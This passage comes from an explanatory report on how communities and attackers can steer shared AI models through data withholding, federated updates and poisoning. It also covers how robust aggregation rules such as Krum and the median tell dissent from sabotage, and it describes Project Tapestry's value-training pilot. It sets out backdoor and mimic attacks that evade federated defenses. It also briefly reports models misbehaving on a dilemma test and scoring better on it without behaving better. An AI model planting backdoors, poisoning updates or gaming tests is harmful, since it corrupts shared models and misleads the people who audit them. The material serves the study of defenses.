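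Hardt and colleagues also considered how a collective could make a model ignore something, and this comes closer to a dispute about values. For example, a group might want a model to disregard a sensitive demographic characteristic. Its members would label their own records with whatever answer is most likely once that characteristic is left out. For an optimal classifier, the collective succeeds with probability at least

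1 − 2 × ((1 − α)/α) × τ

where τ is the average amount by which the characteristic changes the probability of a label. If τ is 0.01 and the collective has a tenth of the data, it succeeds at least 82% of the time. With 1% of the data it has no guarantee at all. The résumé experiments tested only the planting of signals, so this result remains theoretical.

### Collective action in federated learning

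In federated learning, members of a collective can adjust their contributions from round to round, just as attackers can. If they can send any updates they like, Hardt and colleagues show that they can steer the model by sending, on average,

−((1 − α)/α) × (the others' average update) + a push toward the model they want

In the three-party example, the smallest party's update counts for a tenth of the weighted average, and the other two parties' average update is +0.2. The smallest party would have to send −1.8 just to cancel their update, and −2.8 to lower the model weight by 0.1.

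The usual defenses against poisoning, such as caps and medians, would stop this kind of coordination. Differential privacy also makes it harder for a collective to plant a signal, a problem that *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines. Federated learning researchers also tend to see such coordination as hostile. *Power to the Clients* (2025) describes participants who try to preserve their own influence on the final model while erasing everyone else's, and calls them malicious.

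### Several collectives at once

More than one group may try to influence the same model. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each planting its own signal for its own target label. In some cases, groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted. Groups can interfere with each other this way without intending to. In a separate test on film recommendations, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

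Communities that want to pull one model in different directions may have to coordinate with one another as well as among themselves. Theorists have begun to work out the conditions for success. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) relates success to the groups' sizes and how well their aims align, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) covers groups that plant signals or try to remove them. *Sync or Sink* (2025) considers groups whose members may not all carry out the plan correctly.

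One group of users can also help another. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reports a simulation with data from 85,238 users of a book recommender based on a language model. Readers of popular books added lesser-known ones to their shelves, which improved recommendations for people with less common tastes and barely reduced overall accuracy. However, the simulation assumed that 80% of the readers who would otherwise have been correctly recommended a bestseller took part, and few campaigns to benefit a minority get that much help from the majority.

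### When refusal gives data holders power

Data holders have the most leverage when their data is scarce, the developer has no good substitute, enough of them act together, and the developer notices the loss. The ten drug companies in MELLODDY met all four conditions, while users of Google's keyboard meet hardly any.

Synthetic data, which models generate, weakens the second condition. A developer can use an existing model to write examples or judge which of two answers is better. In mathematics and programming, software can check the results, as it did for INTELLECT-2, so a strike by programmers would probably not deprive a developer of training material for long. A model is much less able to supply the medical records of patients who are not in its training data, or the judgments of a community that hardly appears there.

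A developer may still settle for an imitation of those judgments, and may not realize how poor it is, since the people best able to tell are on strike. A drop in quality for one small group can also easily go unnoticed in an average. Strikers therefore need to state publicly what they are withholding and what they want in return.

An even bigger problem is that a strike stops only new data. The developer keeps the text it already has, and deleting that text does not change a trained model unless the developer retrains it. Withholding works best for data that loses value with age, such as news or current slang, and for records that stay with their holders, as in federated learning.

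People also have a reason to let others do the striking. Hardt and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which joining a collective costs each member c, and outsiders receive a fraction γ of the benefit that members get. Joining is worthwhile only if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people have a selfish reason to join only if the collective succeeds more than 40% of the time. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the required probability is 2, which is impossible. A more tactful chatbot is more tactful with everybody, so outsiders get nearly all the benefit (γ is close to 1). A campaign about a model's values therefore needs some other reason for people to join, such as loyalty, payment or membership of a cooperative that bargains for them.

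### What the authors' settlement with Anthropic bought

In the United States, a class action allowed a large group of authors and publishers to benefit from a lawsuit without having to coordinate. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors and their companies sued the developer of the chatbot Claude for downloading books from two pirate collections. The case became a class action, which covers everyone who fits the court's definition unless they opt out.

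The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs and fees. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Only 350 valid opt-out requests arrived in time, covering less than 0.4% of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit and notes that several people have appealed.

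The authors' leverage came from the threat of damages, which could have reached $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion in total. Anthropic stated that no part of either pirated collection was in the training data of its commercially released language models. If so, the leverage did not come from the company needing the pirated copies.

In return for the money, the owners gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They kept the right to sue over what its models produce and over anything it did from August 25, 2025 onward. Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies. The settlement gives Anthropic no license for future training, and the owners get no say in how Claude behaves.

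In their objections, some authors and publishers asked for new licensing schemes, for Claude to credit its sources, for Anthropic to delete models, and for an end to training on scanned books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Only the request for credit would have directly changed how Claude answers people, and it concerned recognition more than the model's priorities.

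A collective license could go further, because owners who negotiate before training can attach conditions to their consent, such as a role in judging the model's answers. But an earlier ruling in the same case limits what American authors can demand. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). If other courts agree, a developer that cannot get a license on good terms can buy a copy instead.

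### The proposal that models visit data

If data is never for sale, a developer cannot get around a refusal by buying it. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, an expert group presented a working paper on what it called a "New Deal for Data". OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2026 India AI Impact Summit* describes the paper's central principle, "Visit, Don't Move", under which AI companies would send their models' weights to secure, locally controlled computing facilities called enclaves. The models would train on the data there. Only the updates would go back to the company, and the raw data would never leave the country.

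This is technically close to federated learning, but access is controlled differently. In Google's keyboard project, Google's server decided which phones took part, whereas here whoever runs the enclave could decide which companies come in. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, says such systems can restrict data to specific approved uses. The enclave's operator could then let a company train a model to diagnose disease but not one to set insurance prices. That would give the data's guardians some influence over the training objective, which few of the arrangements described so far have offered.

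They could also refuse a second visit, but the company would keep the updates from the first. Like the British choirs, they would need a contract and enough bargaining power to influence what happens to the finished model. The company takes a risk too, since its weights must enter a facility it doesn't control. Developers that keep their weights secret may prefer to do without the data.

OpenMined has demonstrated the approach in analyses of genetic data with researchers in Jordan and the Caribbean. Those projects sent algorithms to the data for particular studies, which is much easier than training a large chatbot across many countries. "Visit, Don't Move" is still only a proposal, and it emphasizes national control. A government that runs the enclave could negotiate with foreign companies on behalf of a minority community, but it could also trade away that community's data without asking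 its members.

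## Can a training system tell dissent from sabotage?

A community that wants to change a shared model has to send updates that differ from everyone else's, and so does an attacker. An organizer that discards unusual updates to defend its model may also discard updates from communities it invited to take part.

### How the main robust rules work

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine participant can dictate the result of a weighted average, as it can a plain one, if it knows what the others are sending. Robust rules replace the average with something harder to manipulate.

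For a coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of the parties' updates to each of the model's weights separately. For a trimmed mean, it drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest updates to each weight and averages the rest.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates:

1. The organizer decides how many of the n parties might be malicious. Call this number f. The method's guarantee requires 2f + 2 to be less than n.
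2. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
3. The server adds up the squared distances to those updates, which gives the update's score.
4. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

Suppose ten parties have equal influence, and for one weight in the model, seven send 0 and three send +1. If the organizer allows for three malicious parties, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances from its five closest neighbors. Each 0 matches six others, so its score is 0. Each +1 matches only two others, so its five closest neighbors include three 0s, each at a squared distance of 1, and its score is 3. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, which is a 0.

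| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.30 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one from each end | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two from each end | 0.17 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping three from each end | 0 |
| Median | 0 |
| Krum, allowing for three malicious parties | 0 |

The three parties might be attackers, or they might be language communities that want something the other seven don't. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any rule that uses only the updates must give the same result.

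That result will be wrong in at least one of the two cases. If the goal is to average the honest parties, the correct result is 0 when the three are attackers and 0.3 when they are sincere. An organizer that cannot tell which is true could choose 0.15, but would be off by 0.15 in both cases.

### Errors that more training cannot remove

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that all honest parties draw their data from the same source, so their updates differ only by chance. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) made the same assumption when they analyzed the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Under this assumption, it is reasonable to distrust an update that is far from the rest, and the error shrinks as each party collects more records.

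Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, asked what happens when honest parties really do differ. They proved that for any training method there are cases in which

expected error ≥ constant × δζ²/μ

The error is how much worse the trained model does on the honest parties' data than the best possible model. δ is the share of malicious parties. ζ² is an upper limit on the average squared distance between each honest party's desired change and the average of those changes. μ describes how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best point. The formula doesn't include the number of training rounds, so longer training doesn't help.

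In the ten-party example, more disagreement increases the error of the best compromise. If the three unusual parties send +2 instead of +1, the right answer is either 0 or 0.6, and the best compromise is off by 0.3 either way. This is twice the earlier error, so the squared error quadruples, as does ζ².

This is a worst-case result. Some sabotage is much easier to recognize, such as the malicious adapter updates that *Safe-FedLLM* filters out, and an organizer that knows what kind of attack to expect can look for it. Sabotage is hardest to tell from dissent when the attacker wants something that an honest community might also want.

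Karimireddy and colleagues also showed how to avoid their own bound. If a model has enough weights to fit every honest party's data at once, the honest updates all shrink toward zero as training succeeds, and an attacker who keeps sending large updates becomes easy to spot. This could work for hospitals with different patients or communities that contribute different languages. It does not work for two communities that rank the same answers in opposite order, unless the input indicates which community the model is serving. In the earlier example of frankness and tact, training stopped when the two communities' updates canceled out, although neither community's updates had shrunk to zero.

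Attackers can also avoid looking unusual by all copying one honest party's updates, which gives that party's data far too much influence. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a mimic attack. When 5 of 25 parties did this and the honest parties held different data, a model for recognizing handwritten digits reached 92.7% accuracy with plain averaging but 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. The robust rules did worse than no defense because they favored the updates that the largest number of parties seemed to share.

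### What robust rules do to rare data

These rules can do harm even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained the digit model with 20 honest parties, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Rule | Same mix of data at every party | Different data at each party | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
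| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Accuracy below 90% reportedly corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. The median can also let a narrow majority determine the entire result. If six parties send −1 and five send +1, the average is about −0.09, but the median is −1.

Bucketing, their proposed fix, randomly groups the updates, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to those averages. If the server puts the ten parties into five random pairs, the three +1s land in three different pairs two times out of three. The median of the pair averages is 0.5 when that happens and 0 otherwise. Over many rounds, the median averages about 0.33, so the three parties regain roughly the influence they would have under plain averaging.

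But three attackers would get it back too, and they could send values far above +1. If each sent 1,000, the median would be 500 in two rounds out of three. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing with pairs can double the share of contaminated inputs. An organizer that uses pairs with the median therefore has to be confident that fewer than a quarter of the parties are malicious.

Centered clipping is more promising because it limits influence without trying to identify attackers. The server starts with a guess at the average and caps each update's distance from that guess. With a guess of 0 and a cap of 0.5, the ten parties' combined update is 0.15. The three have half the influence they would have in a plain average and cannot gain more by sending larger numbers. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend this method for practical use, though the organizer still has to set the cap.

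Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, provide the clearest evidence that defenses can exclude honest minorities. They studied backdoors triggered by natural but rare inputs. In one test, attackers taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In others, they taught models to treat positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, or to complete sentences about Athens with unflattering words. The text backdoors are closer to a dispute about values, since a sincere critic of the director might label the tweets similarly.

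Wang and colleagues also gave correctly labeled pictures of Southwest planes to ten honest participants. Krum never selected any of their updates. Multi-Krum, a variant that keeps several updates, occasionally did, but only when more than one of these participants took part in the same round.

Such participants are a natural defense against the attack. When honest participants held some of the rare pictures, their training partly erased the backdoor, and the attack weakened as their share grew. An organizer who rejected the only honest participants with correctly labeled pictures of Southwest planes could lose the data needed to correct the model.

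In another experiment, an honest participant had 588 extra pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum blocked the attacker, but it also rejected this participant, and the finished model was bad at recognizing WOW planes. Without Krum, the model recognized WOW planes better but learned the backdoor.

Other studies suggest the same. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust methods filtered out honest participants with rare data, especially minority groups. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined the median with privacy noise in a system for detecting network attacks. Under strong privacy, the system caught only 52.5% of one rare type of attack and 20% of another, which had just five examples in the test data. They think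 privacy was the main cause, but they used the median throughout their main experiments, so the results don't show how much the median contributed.

Rules that favor badly served groups have the opposite weakness. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) tested a method that gives more weight to parties for whom the model works poorly. When a fifth of the devices had false labels, the method's accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 80.9% to 63.6%, while the accuracy of ordinary training fell only from 80.4% to 77.3%. False labels produce high losses, so the method gave the poisoned devices extra influence. An attacker could probably exploit *APPA*'s adaptive rule similarly, by giving every answer a low score.

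### Vetted members and trusted references

The updates alone can't distinguish dissent from sabotage, so an organizer needs other information. The simplest approach is to admit only known institutions, as Jiang and colleagues suggest for training without a server. An organizer that trusts all ten parties can use the plain average of their updates, and the three dissenters then move the model by 0.3.

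Whoever admits members decides what counts as legitimate dissent, and can easily choose people who agree with them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that when OpenAI chose people to label its data, one of its four criteria was how well they agreed with its own researchers. This check can catch careless workers, but it also screens out careful ones who disagree. Vetting also favors established institutions over informal communities, which may have nobody to vouch for them.

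Jiang and colleagues also propose trusted "anchor" participants. The server would compare each update with the anchors' updates and filter out those that are too large or point in too different a direction. The choice of anchors would therefore nearly decide the dispute. If all the anchors came from the seven parties that sent 0, the server would probably reject every +1, but if one of the three dissenters were an anchor, its update would be evidence that an honest party can send +1.

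The team suggests that future research treat participants as honest if their preferences fall within a certain distance of a shared starting point, and as hostile otherwise. Someone would have to choose the starting point and the distance. An attacker could also stay just inside the boundary, and a sincere community with unusual preferences could fall outside it.

Some recent methods use the majority as the reference. *FedLNS* (2026) describes a filter for language models that looks for two populations among the participants and keeps the one that deviates less, on the grounds that it is more likely to be honest. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) counts a participant as honest if its adapter is compatible with those of a large enough share of the others. If this second rule were applied to the ten parties, each of the seven would match six of its nine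 peers, and each of the three would match only two. A threshold of one half would therefore exclude all three, while a threshold of one fifth would keep all ten.

A server can also check updates against its own examples. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a type of training that deliberately amplifies updates from parties the model serves badly. In the paper's tests, the software multiplied each party's update by its loss, so a party with a loss of 3 had its update amplified three times as much as a party with a loss of 1. A large update might therefore come from a party the model serves badly or from an attacker.

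FUSE gives the server 20 trusted, labeled examples of each category, such as each type of object in a set of photographs. The server works out how training on each category would change the model, then rejects updates that are implausibly large or don't match any mixture of those changes. With ten honest participants and four attackers in each round, its accuracy on small photographs averaged 73.9% under the worst of seven attacks, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier method. Across four datasets, it rejected at most 9.7% of updates from the badly served honest participants.

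FUSE makes progress on telling different needs from sabotage, but its guarantees assume that all parties agree about labels. The parties may have different proportions of truck and plane examples, but "truck" must mean the same thing to all of them. Two communities that disagree about which answer is better do not meet that condition. Whoever labels the server's trusted examples would then be deciding which community is right.

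### Checks on a fixed set of prompts

An organizer could also test how a participant's contribution changes the model's behavior. Jiang and colleagues suggest checking participants' proposed preferences against a set of safe prompts for which the organizer already knows what behavior is acceptable. A participant who rewards instructions for making a weapon would fail this check.

A check like this is useful mainly where almost everyone agrees. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation may produce updates that look the same. Both may fail if the prompts include questions about following a doctor's advice, and pass if the organizer leaves those questions out. Whoever writes the prompts and marks the answers therefore decides which opinions about medicine a participant may hold. A backdoor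 would also pass unless the prompts happened to contain its trigger.

*Fairis* (2026) applies a similar idea to attacks that make a model treat groups unfairly while keeping its overall accuracy normal. Rules based on distance miss these attacks because the updates don't look unusual, so Fairis weights updates by a fairness score instead. This lets an organizer defend a specific value it has stated openly, which participants can at least argue about. But there are many ways to measure fairness, and the organizer has to pick one first.

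Jiang and colleagues admit that anchors and safe prompts would only make attacks harder, and that no existing method solves the underlying problem for preferences. Newer work has improved the tools without removing that problem. For instance, *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but it measures how accurately a rule estimates the honest parties' average, which doesn't help an organizer decide who is honest.

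### Personal models

Ditto, the method that Li and colleagues propose, makes the decision less important by giving each party its own model as well as a shared one. Party k chooses its personal weights, v, to minimize

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) × ‖v − w‖²

Here Fₖ is the error on the party's own data, w is the shared model, and the last term penalizes moving away from w. The party ignores the shared model when λ = 0 and copies it when λ is very large.

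Suppose the data of one of the three dissenting parties favor a value of 1 for a certain weight, while the shared model sets it to 0. If the party's own error is ½(v − 1)², its personal weight will be 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 with λ = 1 and 0.91 with λ = 0.1. A low λ also protects against sabotage. If an attacker moves the shared weight to 10, a party whose data favor 0 ends up with a personal weight of 5 with λ = 1, but 0.91 with λ = 0.1.

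Li and colleagues tested Ditto on handwritten characters, among other tasks. These are average accuracies for honest devices, in percent:

| Condition | Shared model | Each device alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| False labels on 50% of devices | 72.7 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| False labels on 80% of devices | 57.4 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| 20% of devices try to replace the shared model | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

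Ditto did best in every condition except the last, where devices training alone did about as well. Each party decides for itself how much to trust the group, so nobody has to rule on whose views are legitimate. The tests assumed that devices could tell whether an attack was strong and use that to choose λ. Li and colleagues left the study of backdoors for later work.

Later research has looked at how much parties should share. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024) derived conditions under which full collaboration is strictly worse than training partly personal models. The right amount of collaboration depends on how much the parties' data differ and how many attackers the group wants to withstand. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) analyzes models split into personal parts, which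 accommodate honest differences, and a shared part, which a robust rule protects.

Like the personal adapters described earlier, these models do not resolve the dispute over the shared model. If the organizer trains the shared model with the median, the three dissenting parties still have no effect on it.

### Inspecting the data

An auditor who can see the training records has more information than a server that receives only updates. But even with the records, it can be hard to tell a mistake from a minority opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among people who label language data, calls this an unsolved practical challenge.

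*FedPCA* (2025) tries to separate participants with wrong labels from those with rare data, without collecting the records. Each participant sends the server two numbers, its average loss and a measure of how spread out its data are. Rare data tend to produce a high loss and little spread, while wrong labels produce a higher loss than the spread would suggest. This makes sense for photographs, but a community with unusual preferences about ordinary questions could have varied data and a high loss, and so look like a participant with wrong labels.

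Some developers might not want to separate dissent from sabotage. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) describes a way to train image generators that suppresses minority preferences, whether they come from labeling errors or unusual tastes, because both can make the model worse by the majority's standard. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) offers evidence against doing this routinely. It compared ways of handling disagreement among people who rated a chatbot's answers. Keeping every rating reduced the model's toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for taking the majority's view and 0.039 for keeping only answers on which everyone agreed. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all. So dissenting ratings can contain useful information, at least about toxicity.

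An audit is probably more useful for checking where records came from than for judging the opinions in them. An auditor could check whether real people gave the ratings, whether they agreed to this use, and whether one person submitted hundreds of ratings under different names. These checks might distinguish a community from an attacker even if both sent identical updates. The tamper-evident logs that Jiang and colleagues suggest could help, and the cryptographic proofs they also suggest might reduce how much private data an auditor has to see.

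Checking origins wouldn't settle every case. The community that distrusts doctors would pass, because its members mean what they say, but the other participants might still think its influence on medical answers was dangerous. Whether they excluded it, limited its weight or accepted the result, they would be making a decision about values and should expect to justify it to the people affected. Jiang and colleagues leave open who should audit contributions and what a community can do if the finished model harms it.

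## Does training on a community's data change how a model behaves?

A finished chatbot may give the same advice as before even if a community's updates pass every check and change the model's weights. For example, training on Egyptian family law could change how a model advises a couple considering divorce, or it could only make the model better at answering questions about that law.

The most direct test so far is Project Tapestry, launched in April 2026 by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organizations. Institutions in many countries would train one model together, and each could then build its own version to suit its culture, laws and values. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who advises the project, thinks today's open models fall short of this because "almost no one shapes the process" of making them.

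### A shared base and many derivatives

In a reference document from May, the AI Alliance (2026) describes a design called "N+1", which has one shared base model and a separate model for each of N partners. The partners are large organizations such as national laboratories, research institutions and government-backed AI programs. Training follows the rounds of federated learning. Each partner trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps, then sends its update to a central coordinator.

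A partner can also turn the base into a derivative, a version it owns and controls. The partner can train the derivative on data it never uses for the shared model.

The AI Alliance calls this consortium training, and objects that federated learning gives participants "no architectural voice". But the AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* describes consortium training as a special case of federated learning, and the reference document says the difference is in who takes part and how they govern the project. The partners' say in the architecture therefore has to come from how the project is governed.

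### Architecture and policy

Christopher Nguyễn, Project Tapestry's chief architect, wants partners to depend on governance as little as possible. At a planning workshop in Paris in May 2026, he warned against systems whose participants can lose what they built because someone else changed strategy. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), he wanted to enforce sovereignty "through the architecture and not just policy".

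If the architecture lets a partner keep the weights of its derivative model on its own machines, the partner can keep using and changing that model after a quarrel with the consortium. It would miss later improvements to the base model, but nobody else could switch off its model.

Training on a community's data does much less to change the shared base model. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* web page describes the project's operating model as decentralized contribution, centralized technical integration and globally trusted governance. Whoever integrates the updates has to decide which ones to include and how much weight to give each. Dean Wampler, who helps lead the technical design, proposed at the workshop that reviewers approve updates, as maintainers do in open-source software, and be able to reverse any single partner's contribution later. These reviewers would have to distinguish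 updates that reflect disagreement from attempts to sabotage the model.

The AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small working prototype, shows what such rules might look like. Its coordinator rejects updates below a minimum quality and limits any one participant's influence. The quality test could put small communities at a disadvantage, as the contest with few Welsh samples did in the earlier example.

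The base model work group lists two of the most important decisions as open questions: who decides how often partners send updates, and how to weight contributions without letting someone capture the project. CDO Magazine reports that a global board will govern the platform. If the board represents the partners, it could use policy to prevent the central team from having sole control of the base model.

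### What happened when the sites trained together

The project finished its first trials, called Milestone Zero, on September 1, 2026. BharatGen, India's government-funded AI program, and Monash University in Australia took part, with further sites in Sydney and Virginia. The sites exchanged only weights, so all the training data stayed where it was.

When the team halved the number of merges between sites but kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. Between merges, each site's copy trains on that site's own data, so the copies drift apart and their average fits every site less well.

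Merging less often can also change whose data counts. Take one weight, w, and two sites. The first site's error is 2(w − 1)², so its data favor w = 1. The second site's error is ½(w + 1)², so its data favor w = −1, but its error rises only a quarter as steeply. If the sites merge after every small step, they settle where the two slopes cancel:

4(w − 1) + (w + 1) = 0, so w = 0.6

If each site instead trains until it reaches its own best value, the average is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The average error rises from 0.80 to 1.25, which is the kind of loss the team saw. But the second site's error falls from 1.28 to 0.50, while the first site's rises from 0.32 to 2, so the partners have a reason to care who sets the schedule.

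Hardware also affected how much each site influenced the other. The Indian site had more processors and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its peer's updates. In a larger run, a partner with slow machines could have very little effect on its faster peers, regardless of the formal weighting rule. The training coped well with lost connections, because when one site dropped out, the other carried on with the latest update it had.

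These small trials tested whether the method works. The AI Alliance planned to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026, and to attempt a frontier-scale model in 2027 only if it has enough computing power, data and money.

Further training on culturally grounded text changed how a model answered surveys about values, but it did not significantly change how the model behaved in open-ended use. The project made closing the gap between survey answers and behavior one of three goals for Milestone One, planned for September to November 2026. As of November 30, the AI Alliance's blog listed no results from the milestone.

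### The Egyptian test

The project's code repository documents one such test in detail. In *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, a contributor who posts as jneums (2026) asked whether training on text about a culture's moral and social life moves a model toward that culture's values more than training on other text in the same language does.

The test, EXP-001, used two collections of Arabic Wikipedia articles of similar length, one on law, religion, family, civic life and ethics, and the other on subjects such as weather, sports, mathematics and biology. jneums trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with about 4 billion weights, on each collection. Some runs used the chat version, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and others used the base version, which only predicts text.

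The survey had ten questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study that asks people about matters such as God, abortion, respect for authority and trust in strangers. The answers place a country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. jneums scored each of the model's answers by its expected value:

score = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

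where p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first answer and v₁ is that answer's position on the axis. Averaging the five questions for an axis gives the model's position on it.

A model's survey score can move while its behavior hardly changes. For example, suppose a question has three answers, worth −1, 0 and +1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, for a score of +0.10. If training changes the probabilities to 0.23, 0.50 and 0.27, the score falls to +0.04. That shift of 0.06 would be large in this test, but the middle answer is still by far the most likely, so most people who asked the question would get the same reply as before.

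jneums set the conditions for a pass in advance. The model had to move at least 0.05 toward Egypt's position. The collection about values also had to move it further than the neutral collection, by at least twice the standard deviation across repeated runs. And the model could not lose much general ability or become much more willing to answer harmful requests.

Over eleven runs, the difference between the two collections varied a great deal:

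| Run | Version of the model | Advantage of the text about values | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chat | +0.080 | 7.3 |
| 6, with newly collected articles | Chat | −0.008 | −0.3 |
| 7, with four samples of articles | Chat | +0.040 | 0.9 |
| 9, with steadier training | Chat | +0.088 | 2.9 |
| 11, with four samples of articles | Chat | about 0 | about 0 |
| 11, with four samples of articles | Base | +0.051 | 3.0 |

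Run 5's seemingly decisive effect disappeared when jneums collected the articles again. The earlier repeats had all used the same articles, so they could not show how much the result depended on which articles were included. The later runs with four samples were a better test. However, each sample contained 70% of the same pool, so the samples overlapped heavily and probably still understate the uncertainty.

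In the final run, the base model failed the test because it moved 0.039 toward Egypt, short of the 0.05 required by the first condition. It passed every other condition. The neutral text must have moved it about 0.012 the other way, which accounts for part of the 0.051 advantage. Run 10 had passed all the conditions with a shift of 0.051, but it used only one collection of articles and a rough estimate of Egypt's position. jneums replaced that estimate with the published figures before the final run.

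So the content of the text probably did change the base model's survey answers, though only slightly. jneums also checked whether writing style could explain the effect, by training on neutral Arabic prose about history, geography and the arts. That prose moved the model away from Egypt, as the technical articles had. However, the published figures for this check come from the chat version, where the whole effect later vanished.

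### From survey answers to behavior

To measure behavior, jneums gave the model short scenarios and let it write what it would do. Software then compared each reply with a list of possible actions. For example, a reply that deferred to the family's elders would most closely match the option of deferring.

In run 5, neither collection changed this measure. In run 10, the base model's behavior moved 0.067 toward Egypt, slightly more than its survey answers did. jneums published no margin of error for that figure, and one favorable result among several runs is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that the AI Alliance's summary is slightly oversimplified. The tests did not reliably find a change in behavior, but they were too small to rule one out. Even in the larger runs, each collection held fewer than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a national program could supply far more.

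However, EXP-001 was an easy test of a partner's influence in one respect, because the copy it tested had trained on one culture's text and had not yet been merged with other copies. In Tapestry, the coordinator would average that copy's changes with other partners' changes, which would usually weaken the copy's effect on the shared base. jneums wrote a simulation to test whether several cultures stay distinct after averaging, but ran it only on a toy model.

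Other research also gives reason to doubt that local text is enough. *Fluent but Foreign (2025)* compared six models built for Indian languages with six global models, using the World Values Survey and questions written by community members. The Indian models fit Indian values no better than the global ones did, and regional fine-tuning did not help, so a model can become fluent in Hindi and still keep the priorities it learned elsewhere. This matters for Tapestry because BharatGen is to anchor India's part in it, as the AI Alliance announced in June.

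Pourdavood (2026) tested how values appear in advice, which is closer to how people use chatbots than survey questions are. The study put 55 items from the World Values Survey to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, first as direct questions and then as requests for help. For example, a question asking the model to rate homosexuality on a scale might become a parent's question about what to do about a son who has just come out. When the prompt described the user's cultural background, Claude adjusted its tone somewhat, but its position hardly changed.

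This result concerns prompts, and retraining can change a model more than a prompt can. But the result shows how easily someone could mistake a change in a model's wording for a change in its values. A model might mention family honor and religious duty to a parent in Cairo, then recommend exactly what it would have recommended to a parent in Chicago.

### How far value training generalizes

Developers who train values directly, with full control of the model, have also had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some training carries over to very different situations. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the models' misbehavior to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced a fictional dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped,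 as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, because it raised scores on that test without improving the models' behavior in separate audits. Similarly, if a partner trains its model on survey answers, the model might learn how Egyptians answer ten questions but apply none of it when a user asks for advice.

*From Surveys to Narratives* found that training on World Values Survey data alone can make different cultures' norms look more alike and interfere with a model's factual knowledge. The study supplemented the survey data with narratives. Unlike a survey answer, a story about how a family settles an inheritance dispute shows which considerations outweighed others.

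A more recent assessment from Anthropic is less optimistic. Jack Lindsey, writing for its interpretability team in December 2026, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, since some kinds of training can generalize much better than most. But if a developer with Anthropic's resources often gets narrow effects, a partner that adds a collection of local text should not expect broad ones.

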